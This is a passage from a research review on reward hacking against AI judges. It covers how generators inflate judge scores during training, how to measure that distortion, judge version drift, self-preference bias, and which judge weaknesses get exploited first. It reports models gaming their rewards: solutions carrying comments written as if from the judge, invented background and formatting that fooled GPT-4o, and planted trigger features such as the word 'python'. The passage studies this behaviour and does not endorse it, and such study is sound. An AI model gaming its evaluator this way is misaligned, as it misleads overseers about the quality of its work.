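If the developer keeps the old judge, it may be worse at grading a newer generator. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models. On hard mathematics problems, all of these judges were less accurate when they graded answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on newer answers did better with older ones. General-purpose models used as judges may behave differently, but the developer can easily check for this risk by measuring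 the old judge's false-positive rate on outputs from both generators before optimisation begins.

### When a version changes or disappears

A crossed design requires access to the old models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that companies may retire a model or update it without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an earlier evaluation with the same judge. New versions also come out often. According to Guo, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

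Researchers should therefore record the exact version of each model. Pan and colleagues give a dated name for GPT-3.5, "gpt-3.5-turbo-1106", but only "gpt-4" for the other model, which doesn't identify the version they used. Saving every draft, prompt and score is equally important. If a company retires the old judge, nobody can optimise the new generator against it, but the new judge can still score the saved drafts, and current experts can rate them. A judge with openly available weights avoids much of this problem, because the developer can keep a copy.

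*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects unannounced changes to the judge using *anchor texts*, a set of human-rated texts that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The texts and their human ratings never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of evaluations. The method detected the new judge in all 60 simulated runs and never attributed the change to the system under evaluation, even though scores moved by only 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

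Frequent checks need a statistical method designed for repeated testing. Li also ran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, because each additional test added another chance of a false positive. In a short experiment, it is simpler to plan one check before optimisation and one after.

### What to hold fixed

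A fair comparison of two generators keeps everything else the same as far as possible:

| Hold fixed | How | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Starting texts | Give both generators the same human-written drafts | Use the same prompts and report the starting scores |
| Rubric | Use one version, even if a better one now exists | Score both generations' outputs with each version |
| Raters | Have one group rate outputs from both generations in random order | Have both groups rate the same anchor texts |
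| Judge and generator versions | Record dated names or keep copies of the weights | Rescore saved outputs with the current judge |
| Amount of optimisation | Match rounds, samples and visible history, or the distance from the starting model | Report results at several amounts |

Shared starting texts have a further advantage. If the judge, rubric and raters are also the same, both generators have the same starting scores, which cancel when one distortion is subtracted from the other:

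$$D_{\text{new}} - D_{\text{old}} = (J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}}) - (H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}).$$

Here $D$ is the distortion, and $J$ and $H$ are the judge's and the experts' average scores for the final drafts. The developer can compare the generators without asking experts to rate the starting texts, but needs those ratings to calculate either generator's distortion on its own.

Anchor texts can also show whether one group of raters is stricter than another. If the old group gave the anchors an average of 6.5 and the new group gives them 6.1, the developer can add 0.4 to the new group's ratings. This works only if the new group is stricter by about the same amount on good and bad work, so the anchors should cover the full range of quality. If the same group rated the first and last drafts, only a comparison of final gaps needs this correction.

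### Equal steps are not equal pressure

Two generators can go through the same number of training steps and change by very different amounts. The KL divergence between a trained generator and its starting model shows the difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$, and $\pi_t(y)$ is the probability after $t$ training steps. If training raises the probability of an answer from 0.001 to 0.02, the logarithm of the ratio is log 20, or about 3.0. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over answers the trained model writes, so it is zero if the model hasn't changed.

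The following invented figures show why the choice matters:

| | Smaller generator: divergence | Smaller generator: distortion | Larger generator: divergence | Larger generator: distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Step 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.8 |

The larger generator has more distortion than the smaller one at step 100 (0.8 against 0.5), but less at a divergence of 4 (0.4 against 0.5). The first comparison matters to a developer who always trains for 100 steps, and the second to one who limits how far a model may diverge. In an early set of runs, Wang also found that the apparent effect of generator size depended on whether the comparison used steps or divergence.

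Divergence is an imperfect measure of pressure. It adds up over all the words in an answer, so a model that writes longer answers can have a higher total even if each word choice has changed by the same amount. In best-of-n sampling, two generators with the same number of samples have the same calculated divergence, but the one with more varied answers gives the judge a wider range to choose from. For a revision loop, which involves no training, the practical choice is to match the number of rounds, the visible history and the length of the judge's advice. Reporting the distortion at several points is best, because a conclusion that holds at only one may depend on where the researcher stopped.

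### Less room to rise

Equal pressure still doesn't make two distortions comparable if one model starts much closer to the top of the scale. Suppose the judge gives the older model's first drafts 6.0 out of 10 and the newer model's 8.5. Optimisation then takes each score 60% of the way to 10, while the experts' ratings stay level:

| | Judge, first to last draft | Room to rise | Distortion | Distortion divided by room |
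|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 6.0 → 8.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Newer model | 8.5 → 9.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The newer model's distortion is less than half the older model's, although both models used the same share of the room between their starting score and the maximum. Dividing by this room shows the similarity, but it assumes that a rise from 8.5 to 9.4 is equivalent to one from 6.0 to 8.4. The resulting ratio is also unreliable near the maximum: for a model that starts at 9.8, a chance increase of 0.1 gives a ratio of 0.5.

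A better remedy is to change the experiment so that both models' scores have room to rise. In a revision study, both models can start from the same mediocre human drafts. In a training study, each model writes its own first answers, so researchers can use harder tasks instead.

### Three generator sizes against one judge

In one set of experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the generator. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak training judge. The training settings, the 300 test questions and the panel of three stronger models also stayed the same.

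At the first checkpoint, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited criteria for each generator. By the end of training, this exploitation rate had risen by about 25 percentage points in all three runs, so using a larger generator didn't reduce exploitation of this judge.

The training judge's scores reached similar levels in all three runs, but the panel's scores were higher for the larger generators. The final gap between the judge and the panel was therefore smaller for the larger models, while the exploitation rate was about the same. Reporting only the gap would suggest that larger models exploit the judge less. Readers couldn't tell from the exploitation rate alone that the larger models' answers met more of the criteria. The distortion could differ from both measures because it also depends on each model's starting scores.

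The runs ended at step 475 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 450 for the 14-billion model and 400 for the 32-billion model. The panel judged the two smaller models to be at their best at steps 250 and 200 respectively, but the largest at its last checkpoint. Nobody knows whether the largest model's answers would have got worse with another 75 steps.

The experiment had only one training run per size and no expert ratings. All three models belong to the same generation, and a newer generation may differ in its training data and methods as well as its size. To test the effect of training data and methods, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with, for example, an older and a newer Qwen model of the same size and keep GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

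### How many essays a comparison needs

A difference between two generations may also be due to chance, especially in a study as small as the essay experiment. In an invented example, a developer calculates the distortion separately for each of 23 essays, and these values have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

$$\pm\, 2.07 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{23}} = \pm\, 0.65.$$

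The factor 2.07 comes from the t-distribution for 23 observations. If the average distortion is 1.2, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.85, so the developer can be fairly confident that the judge's scores rose more than the experts'.

Comparing two models is harder because both averages are uncertain. If the two models revise the same essays, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their distortions, the difference for each essay has a standard deviation of

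$$s = 1.5\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With no correlation, $s$ is about 2.12, and the interval for the average difference is about ±0.92. The difference between distortions of 2.0 and 1.2 would then be 0.8 ± 0.92. This interval includes zero, so 23 essays would not be enough to show that the newer model is better.

A developer can calculate the required number of essays in advance. Zhang and Yang use the rule that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times as large as its standard error. For an effect $\delta$, this means

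$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.5 points therefore takes about 141 essays if the distortions are uncorrelated. Having three experts rate each model's final draft of every essay would require 846 ratings. With 23 essays, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 points or more.

Using the same starting essays for both models usually makes the comparison more precise. Some essays are harder to improve than others, and any error in a starting score shifts both models' distortions in the same direction. If the correlation between the two models' distortions is 0.5 as a result, the interval with 23 essays shrinks to ±0.65, and about 71 essays are enough to detect a difference of 0.5.

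Adding essays usually helps more than adding experts per essay. Suppose each expert's random error has a standard deviation of 1.2 and three experts rate each draft. Their errors contribute 0.96 to the total variance of 2.25 in one model's distortions. Doubling the number of experts per draft lowers the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.33 and makes the interval 11% narrower. Doubling the number of essays instead requires the same number of ratings but makes the interval about 29% narrower.

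If a study doesn't find a difference, it should report how large a difference the data can rule out. Zhang and Yang had models revise 20 proposals for six rounds. Revision with a judge raised scores by 0.062 more than a generic control did, which could easily be chance. They conclude only that the data exclude a difference of 0.262 or more, not that the two methods are equivalent.

In a training study, rating more answers can't replace repeating the run. In one of Wang's set-ups, four runs differed only in their random seed. Three reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 at steps 51, 88 and 90, and the fourth had not reached it by step 150. A thousand expert ratings from one of these runs would give a precise result for that run, but that result could still be far from the method's average.

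### Combining a few expert ratings with many judge scores

When experts can rate only a small sample, the judge's scores for all the other outputs can still help to estimate the experts' average. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2023, called *prediction-powered inference*. As *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains, it combines a few human ratings with many automatic ones to give a confidence interval for the average human rating. The basic estimate is

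$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - J_i).$$

The first term is the judge's average over all $N$ outputs. The second is a correction, the average difference between the experts' and the judge's scores in a random sample of $n$ outputs. If the judge's average is 8.0 and experts score the sampled outputs an average of 1.9 points lower than the judge does, the estimate is 8.0 − 1.9 = 6.1. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same two terms to estimate how often people would prefer one model's answers to another's.

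The correction has to be estimated from the outputs it corrects. Suppose that before optimisation, experts scored the outputs only 0.1 points lower than the judge. Reusing that correction at the end would give 8.0 − 0.1 = 7.9 instead of 6.1. The error of 1.8 points is exactly the distortion, because the gap between judge and experts grew by that amount during optimisation and the old correction leaves out that growth. A developer therefore needs a new sample of expert ratings at every checkpoint where the estimate will be used.

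In this basic form, the method doesn't make the estimate of the distortion more precise, because subtracting the estimated expert average from the judge's average leaves only the correction, which comes entirely from the rated sample. The extra judge scores do improve the estimate of the experts' average, which helps check whether quality has fallen.

The benefit also depends on how well the judge tracks differences in quality. Suppose a developer has 2,000 outputs and expert ratings for 100 of them, and those ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The expert ratings alone give an interval of about ±0.29. If the differences between the judge's and the experts' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.9, the combined estimate has an interval of about ±0.19. But if optimisation leads the judge to give almost every output an 8, the differences vary as much as the expert ratings do, and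 the interval is again about ±0.29.

If a judge's scores have become mostly noise, using them could even make the estimate worse than it would be with the expert ratings alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by weighting the judge's scores. If the scores don't make the estimate more precise, their weight falls towards zero and the result depends almost entirely on the expert ratings. This safeguard is useful during training because a judge that was informative at the first checkpoint may be nearly useless by the last.

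The developer can give outputs different chances of selection for the sample, as long as it knows each chance and corrects for it. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a language model's stated confidence to decide which items people should check. For optimised outputs, this could waste expert ratings, because a judge may be most confident about the answers it overrates. Every output therefore needs a reasonable chance of expert review, including those the judge confidently gives full marks.

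## Why some models show larger distortions than others

A developer who finds that one model distorts a judge's scores more than another needs to know why before choosing a remedy. A better judge may help if the old one was too weak, but it may not if the model has a habit that even accurate judges reward. The difference may also be due to chance, so the developer should repeat the runs before changing anything.

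### The judge's ability or the generator's lead

Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs showed that weak judges are easier to exploit than strong ones. This may depend only on the judge's own ability, or it may depend on the judge's ability relative to the generator's, since a generator that understands a task better than its judge can make mistakes that the judge can't detect.

If the size of the distortion depends on the judge's ability alone, a developer who finds a reliable judge can keep using it as the generator improves. If it depends on how the judge's ability compares with the generator's, every better generator needs a better judge, and the most capable model would have no suitable judge.

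Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the generator. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge had no answer key and voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Later in training, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if they came from someone else, such as the judge.

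Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The generator exploited this judge faster, but both explanations predict that result, because weakening the judge lowered its ability and also increased the generator's lead over it.

The main experiment is harder to explain by the generator's lead alone. The generator also learned to criticise solutions, and the judge read a short critique before voting. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without critiques, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% rather than 72.6%. Both setups used the same two models, so the information the judge received must also matter. Part of the delay in the judge's decline arose because the runs with critiques used a learning rate four times lower and spent half of each batch on training the critic, but slower training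 doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

A model's ability as a judge also depends on the form of its task. The generator exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions side by side than when it judged one at a time. Zhou's judge became much harder to fool when it had to solve the problem first.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) describes oversight as a contest in which each side has a rating, as in chess, and only the difference in ratings affects the chance of winning. A judge rated 400 points below its opponent would win about 9% of the time. In one of the paper's debate tests, however, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, so the judge's ability decided the results.

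A study that Gupta and Joshi cite better supports the idea that relative ability matters. A judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Stronger generators evidently make more convincing mistakes. But the study used fixed sets of outputs, so its results explain why the gap may be large before optimisation begins, not how much optimisation adds.

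### Twelve pairs of small models

To separate the two explanations, Wang trained two Qwen2.5 generators on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Before training, the one with 0.5 billion parameters solved 33% of 200 test problems, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 61%. Wang paired these generators with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and ran each of the 12 pairs two to four times. The judges saw a problem and a solution but no answer key, and had to answer yes or no without reasoning.

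Before training, Wang measured each judge's ability by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.7 and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every correct answer above every wrong one gives 1.

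The table shows the smaller generator's results with seven judges. "Plateau" refers to the plateau of the fooled fraction. Distortion is in percentage points and is calculated from the averages for the test problems before training and at step 150.

| Judge | AUC | Plateau | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 11 |
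| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 42 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 31 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 47 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 53 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 69 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 56 |

The distortion ranges from 11 to 69 points, even though the generator, problems and training method are the same. It is generally larger for judges with a lower AUC. Within each family, the larger judge also had the lower plateau.

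Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The negative correlation means that generators tended to fool the better judges less thoroughly.

But this pattern fits both explanations. With the same generator throughout, a judge with a higher AUC also has a larger lead over the generator. Wang measures the judge's lead as

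$$\text{lead} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the generator's accuracy before training. For the Qwen 3B judge and the smaller generator, the lead is ln(0.844/0.156) − ln(0.33/0.67), or 2.40. This is a rough measure, because recognising a correct solution and producing one are different skills.

If relative ability decides the outcome, a generator should need longer to fool a judge with a larger lead. Wang planned two comparisons in which the judge with the larger lead had the lower AUC. The onsets below use a fooled fraction of 0.3 as the threshold:

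| | Judge's lead | AUC | Onset | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller generator, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | step 17 | 0.82 |
| Larger generator, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | step 45 | 0.41 |
| | | | | |
| Smaller generator, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | step 14 | 0.98 |
| Larger generator, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | step 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its generator was fooled sooner and more thoroughly. This contradicts the relative-ability explanation and fits the view that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead.

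Wang still concludes that 12 pairs can't formally separate the two explanations. The plateau's correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but the 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations just reached zero. The explanations are hard to separate because AUC and the lead rank the judges in the same order for any one generator, so only comparisons between the two generators can help. A clearer test would need several generators of very different ability. The intervals are also too narrow, because Wang treated the pairs as independent although many share a judge or a generator.

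The experiment hardly tested the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than its generator. Only Qwen3-0.6B had fewer parameters than its generator, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% against the generator's 61%). Qwen3-0.6B reached a plateau of 0.98 with the larger generator, while Llama 3B reached only 0.80 with the same generator and nearly the same AUC. AUC therefore doesn't explain all the differences between judges.

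Other evidence also suggests that the judge's size matters more than the generator's. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar exploitation rates for three generator sizes, and Wang notes that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a generator with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Wang also cites a study of creative writing by Raychev and colleagues, which varied both models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the judge's size mattered most. The ICLR conference did not accept that study, so it is weak evidence, but it is one of the few that tested writing.

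### Would a perfect judge have helped?

If judge scores rise while accuracy stays flat, the cause may be a generator that is too small to improve or training that is too short, rather than the judge. Wang therefore repeated the training with the answer key as the reward.

With the answer key as the source of reward, the larger generator's accuracy on 500 test problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). With AI judges, no pair's average accuracy on the 200 test problems rose by more than 3.7 points. The judge's reward therefore seems to have prevented a possible improvement in the larger generator. The smaller generator gained only 2.2 points even with the answer key, and the interval included zero, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges. This doesn't explain the falls in accuracy with the weaker judges. The answer-key control had only two runs per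 generator, but any study that attributes flat quality to a judge should include a similar control.

Most of the answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The solution gets each number right but adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen 7B judge accepted it. Of 220 such answers, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem and 54 in a calculation. Calculation mistakes were no more common with weaker judges, so the generators did not seem to be specifically exploiting weak judges' poor arithmetic.

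Wang also tested eight candidate measures in search of a better early warning than AUC. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the plateaus of the first eight pairs, compared with 0.76 for AUC. On three new judges, it put two in the wrong order, while AUC ordered all three correctly. Three judges are too few to show which measure is better, because a random order would be correct one time in six. Still, the result illustrates the risk of choosing a predictor after seeing the outcomes it is supposed to predict.

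### Biases that accompany good or bad work

A judge may have a serious weakness that a generator never discovers. Wang and colleagues, who did not write the 12-pair study, planted a bias in the judge in eight runs. In two of them, the generator never discovered the bias. In the other six, the time at which it began exploiting the bias varied widely.

The researchers suspected that a generator finds a bias sooner if the rewarded feature doesn't conflict with good work. To test this, they measured how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 training steps, before any hacking. The *odds ratio* is the feature's odds of appearing in successful answers divided by its odds in unsuccessful ones. Suppose 20 of 100 successful answers contain self-praise and 33 of 100 unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 20/80 and 33/67, so the ratio is about 0.5. A ratio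 of 1 means that the feature is unrelated to success, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Tasks | Feature the judge rewarded | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| General instructions | a certain layout | 0.86 | step 301 |
| General instructions | certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| Health questions | self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
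| Health questions | certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| Health questions | a phrase of blessing | 1.02 | step 68 |

For both kinds of task, the generator began exploiting a feature sooner when the feature's odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary training makes a feature more common if it appears in good answers, which gives the generator more chances to collect the bonus. However, the features exploited fastest were roughly neutral, with odds ratios close to 1. The clearest finding is for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers and took the generator much longer to exploit.

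Once the generator had found a bias, its use of the feature usually grew quickly. The exception was the layout, whose share of answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was large or small. The layout was also the hardest feature to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. A more capable generator might therefore exploit a difficult format faster, even with the same judge.

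The evidence comes from one 4-billion-parameter generator, with a single run for each row of the table and success measured by an AI judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in the two settings without hacking, and that longer training might have changed the result.

### How often a generator stumbles on a weakness

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which weakness a generator would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with judges that could see the correct answer. Some of these judges nevertheless accept certain answers that contain no solution at all. The researchers studied 14 such patterns and calculated each one's *exposure*:

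$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the generator's answers that show the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts the pattern as correct. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers has an exposure of about 2.3, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Someone who checked only the judge would consider the rarer pattern more dangerous, but training initially rewards the more common one more often.

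This generator almost never produces these patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues found 19 cases in 174,760 answers, an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all of them. They therefore added the patterns to the examples they used to prepare the generator for training and varied how often each appeared. This separated a pattern's frequency from the judge's tendency to accept it.

The generator exploited a weakness in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in six runs, and frequency alone did so in two. In six further runs with only two added patterns, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance and were right every time. In four of these, the generator first exploited the pattern with the lower acceptance rate, which it produced 3.6 to 5.6 times as often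 as the other.

Exposure also predicted when a pattern's use took off. In the main runs, the generator collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before that point, so a pattern with twice the exposure took off about twice as early. Exposure can't predict what happens later in a run, because once one pattern fills most of the outputs, another that the judge accepts more often may replace it.

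This explains why correcting one known weakness in the judge may achieve little. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that the generator had exploited first. The generator then exploited a different pattern, and reward hacking began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

In one comparison of two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit. The judge that was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers led to reward hacking in all three runs on difficult problems, while the judge that was 93.3% accurate did so in only one of three. In the 12-pair study, by contrast, better judges were harder to fool. The results probably differ because the generators in the 12-pair study exploited ordinary wrong solutions, which were already common in the sample used to calculate AUC. The patterns exploited in the two-judge comparison were almost absent from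 ordinary answers, so an accuracy check would hardly test the judges on them.

The experiment's main weakness is that the patterns appear at artificial frequencies. The added patterns made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six further runs. Three control runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. At an exposure of 0.03, it would take almost 8,000 steps to accumulate 234 rewards. The method can only compare patterns that researchers already know to look for.

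Gupta and Joshi cite supporting evidence from a controlled study of arithmetic by Egashira and colleagues. The damage from a weakness planted in the checker depended on the product of how often the generator triggered it at first and how much more reward it earned than other answers. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the weakness. A weakness that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the generator could usually earn more by solving the problem.

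### Why difficult prompts are more dangerous

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the generator exploited the judges only on difficult problems, which it had solved in one or two of eight attempts before the patterns were added. No pattern became common on easier problems, which it had solved in five to seven attempts. This difference comes from how GRPO compares the answers in a group.

Suppose that the judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, giving each accepted answer a reward of 1 and each rejected one 0. An accepted answer then has a normalized score of

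$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An answer that deceives the judge therefore has much more influence on training when the other answers fail. In the experiment, such an answer carried about 2.6 times as much weight on difficult problems as on easy ones.

Training can even discourage a pattern on easy problems. Suppose the judge accepts half of the answers that use the pattern. That rate is above average on difficult problems, where the judge accepts about 20% of all answers, so training encourages the pattern there. On easy problems the judge accepts about 64% of all answers, so the same rate is below average and training discourages the pattern.

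Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the generator exploited the judge on the difficult set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. The two sets also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

When a developer compares model generations on the same prompts, the newer model solves more of them, so undeserved credit gives it less of an advantage. Its distortion may be smaller even if the judge's weaknesses are just as easy to exploit. If the developer gives the newer model harder tasks, the distortion may grow again. Rubric scores have many possible values instead of just 0 and 1, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but the same normalization does.

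### Judges that favour their own model or family

In the essay study, Pan and colleagues suspected that the generator and judge took the same shortcuts because they were the same model, but their results suggested that the shared conversation was the more likely cause. Later studies examine a simpler possibility, *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model or a related one.

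A judge may prefer its own answers because they are the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares a judge's ranking of its own medical answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge in that study ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments.

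Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own outputs, so the judges were probably responding to the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that links this self-preference to how probable the judge finds the wording. If that is the cause, removing names from outputs will not make a judge impartial.

Only some judges favour models from their own family. After accounting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often judges preferred smaller models from their own families with how often other judges preferred those same models. The difference was +3.8% for Gemma, +2.6% for Llama, and −2.8% for Qwen.

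A judge's bias toward its own model family can be larger when it grades with a rubric. On HealthBench, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma judges overrated Gemma models, in one case by nearly 11 points, while Llama judges showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check, so exact criteria may reduce it.

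All these studies measured how judges score finished answers, not distortion. If a judge gives text by its own model 0.5 extra points, the bonus cancels out of the distortion when that model writes both the first and last drafts. But if a person writes the first draft and the model revises it, only the revision receives the bonus, and the distortion rises by 0.5. This could have happened in the essay study, although the offline scores suggest the effect was small.

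Training could also make a generator from another family write more like its judge. When Wang trained Qwen generators against the Llama 3B judge, some of them stopped ending with a row of hash signs and began writing "The answer is", as Llama models often do. This may be imitation, although generators trained against an OLMo judge also stopped using the hash signs.

In the 12-pair study, judges were not easier to exploit when they came from the same model family as the generator. Of the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Qwen had the lowest plateau when the generator was also a Qwen model. But Qwen was also the most accurate of the three, which may have hidden a family effect. Measuring that effect would require judges from different families with the same AUC.

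### One run in sixteen

Two training runs can also differ by chance. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 runs with four models and four mixtures of rewards, and only one run showed obvious reward hacking. In that run, Qwen3-4B trained on general-knowledge questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one.

After about 400 steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate test rose from about 5% to about 95%. At the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of answers correct on a fixed sample of 150 test questions, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer. Su does not explain the gap between the 95% and 31.3% figures, but both are much higher than the model's real accuracy. The model had learned to add headings, bullet points and invented background information.

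The other models could have exploited the same weakness in the judge. When GPT-4o reformatted their answers with headings and bullet points, without changing the content, their scores rose by 7 to 13 points. The judge's weakness alone therefore can't explain why only one model exploited it.

One in twelve is a fairer count than one in sixteen, because four runs used only mathematics problems with automatic checks and could not have rewarded this trick. Su also reports no repeated runs of the same configuration, so it is unclear whether another run might have avoided the trick or whether this model and reward are especially likely to lead to it.

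After switching to a shorter judge prompt, Su saw no more reward hacking in many further runs. The new prompt may have helped, but hacking was rare enough that its absence could also be luck. If one run in twelve leads to hacking, there is a 35% chance that a dozen new runs will all avoid it, even if the new prompt makes no difference.

Repeated runs give better evidence that chance contributes to differences between models. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs against the same judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, although only the random seed differed. At that rate, a study with one run for each of two identical models would find hacking in exactly one of them half the time. With three runs per model, there is about a 3% chance that all the runs of one model are hacked and none of the runs of the other are.

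Part of the luck comes from how often a generator earns undeserved credit for a pattern. If this happens three times per step, every run will encounter it almost immediately. If it happens on average 0.003 times per step, about 41% of runs will go 300 steps without it, provided that the rate stays constant.

### How strong the evidence is

These explanations can all be true at once. The judge's ability affects how often it accepts bad answers, and belonging to the same model family as the generator may affect which ones it accepts. The generator's tendencies determine how often it produces such answers, and the difficulty of the task affects how much the generator gains from them.

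However, very little of the evidence comes from experts. Most experiments used answer keys or AI judges to decide what was correct. An answer key is more reliable than a panel of experts for school mathematics, but it treats each answer as either right or wrong. None of the training experiments shows how experts would rate an essay or a medical answer that mixes real improvement with exploitation of the judge. The most detailed experiments also trained generators with at most 4 billion parameters.

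| Explanation | Main evidence | Ground truth | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own ability | Wang's 12 pairs, and Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges | answer key; panel of AI models | moderate |
| The generator's lead over the judge | Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge | answer key | low, because the judge's own ability changed too |
| How easily the generator finds a weakness | Lyu and colleagues' predictions, and Wang and colleagues' planted biases | answer key; AI judge | fairly high for known patterns in small models, low elsewhere |
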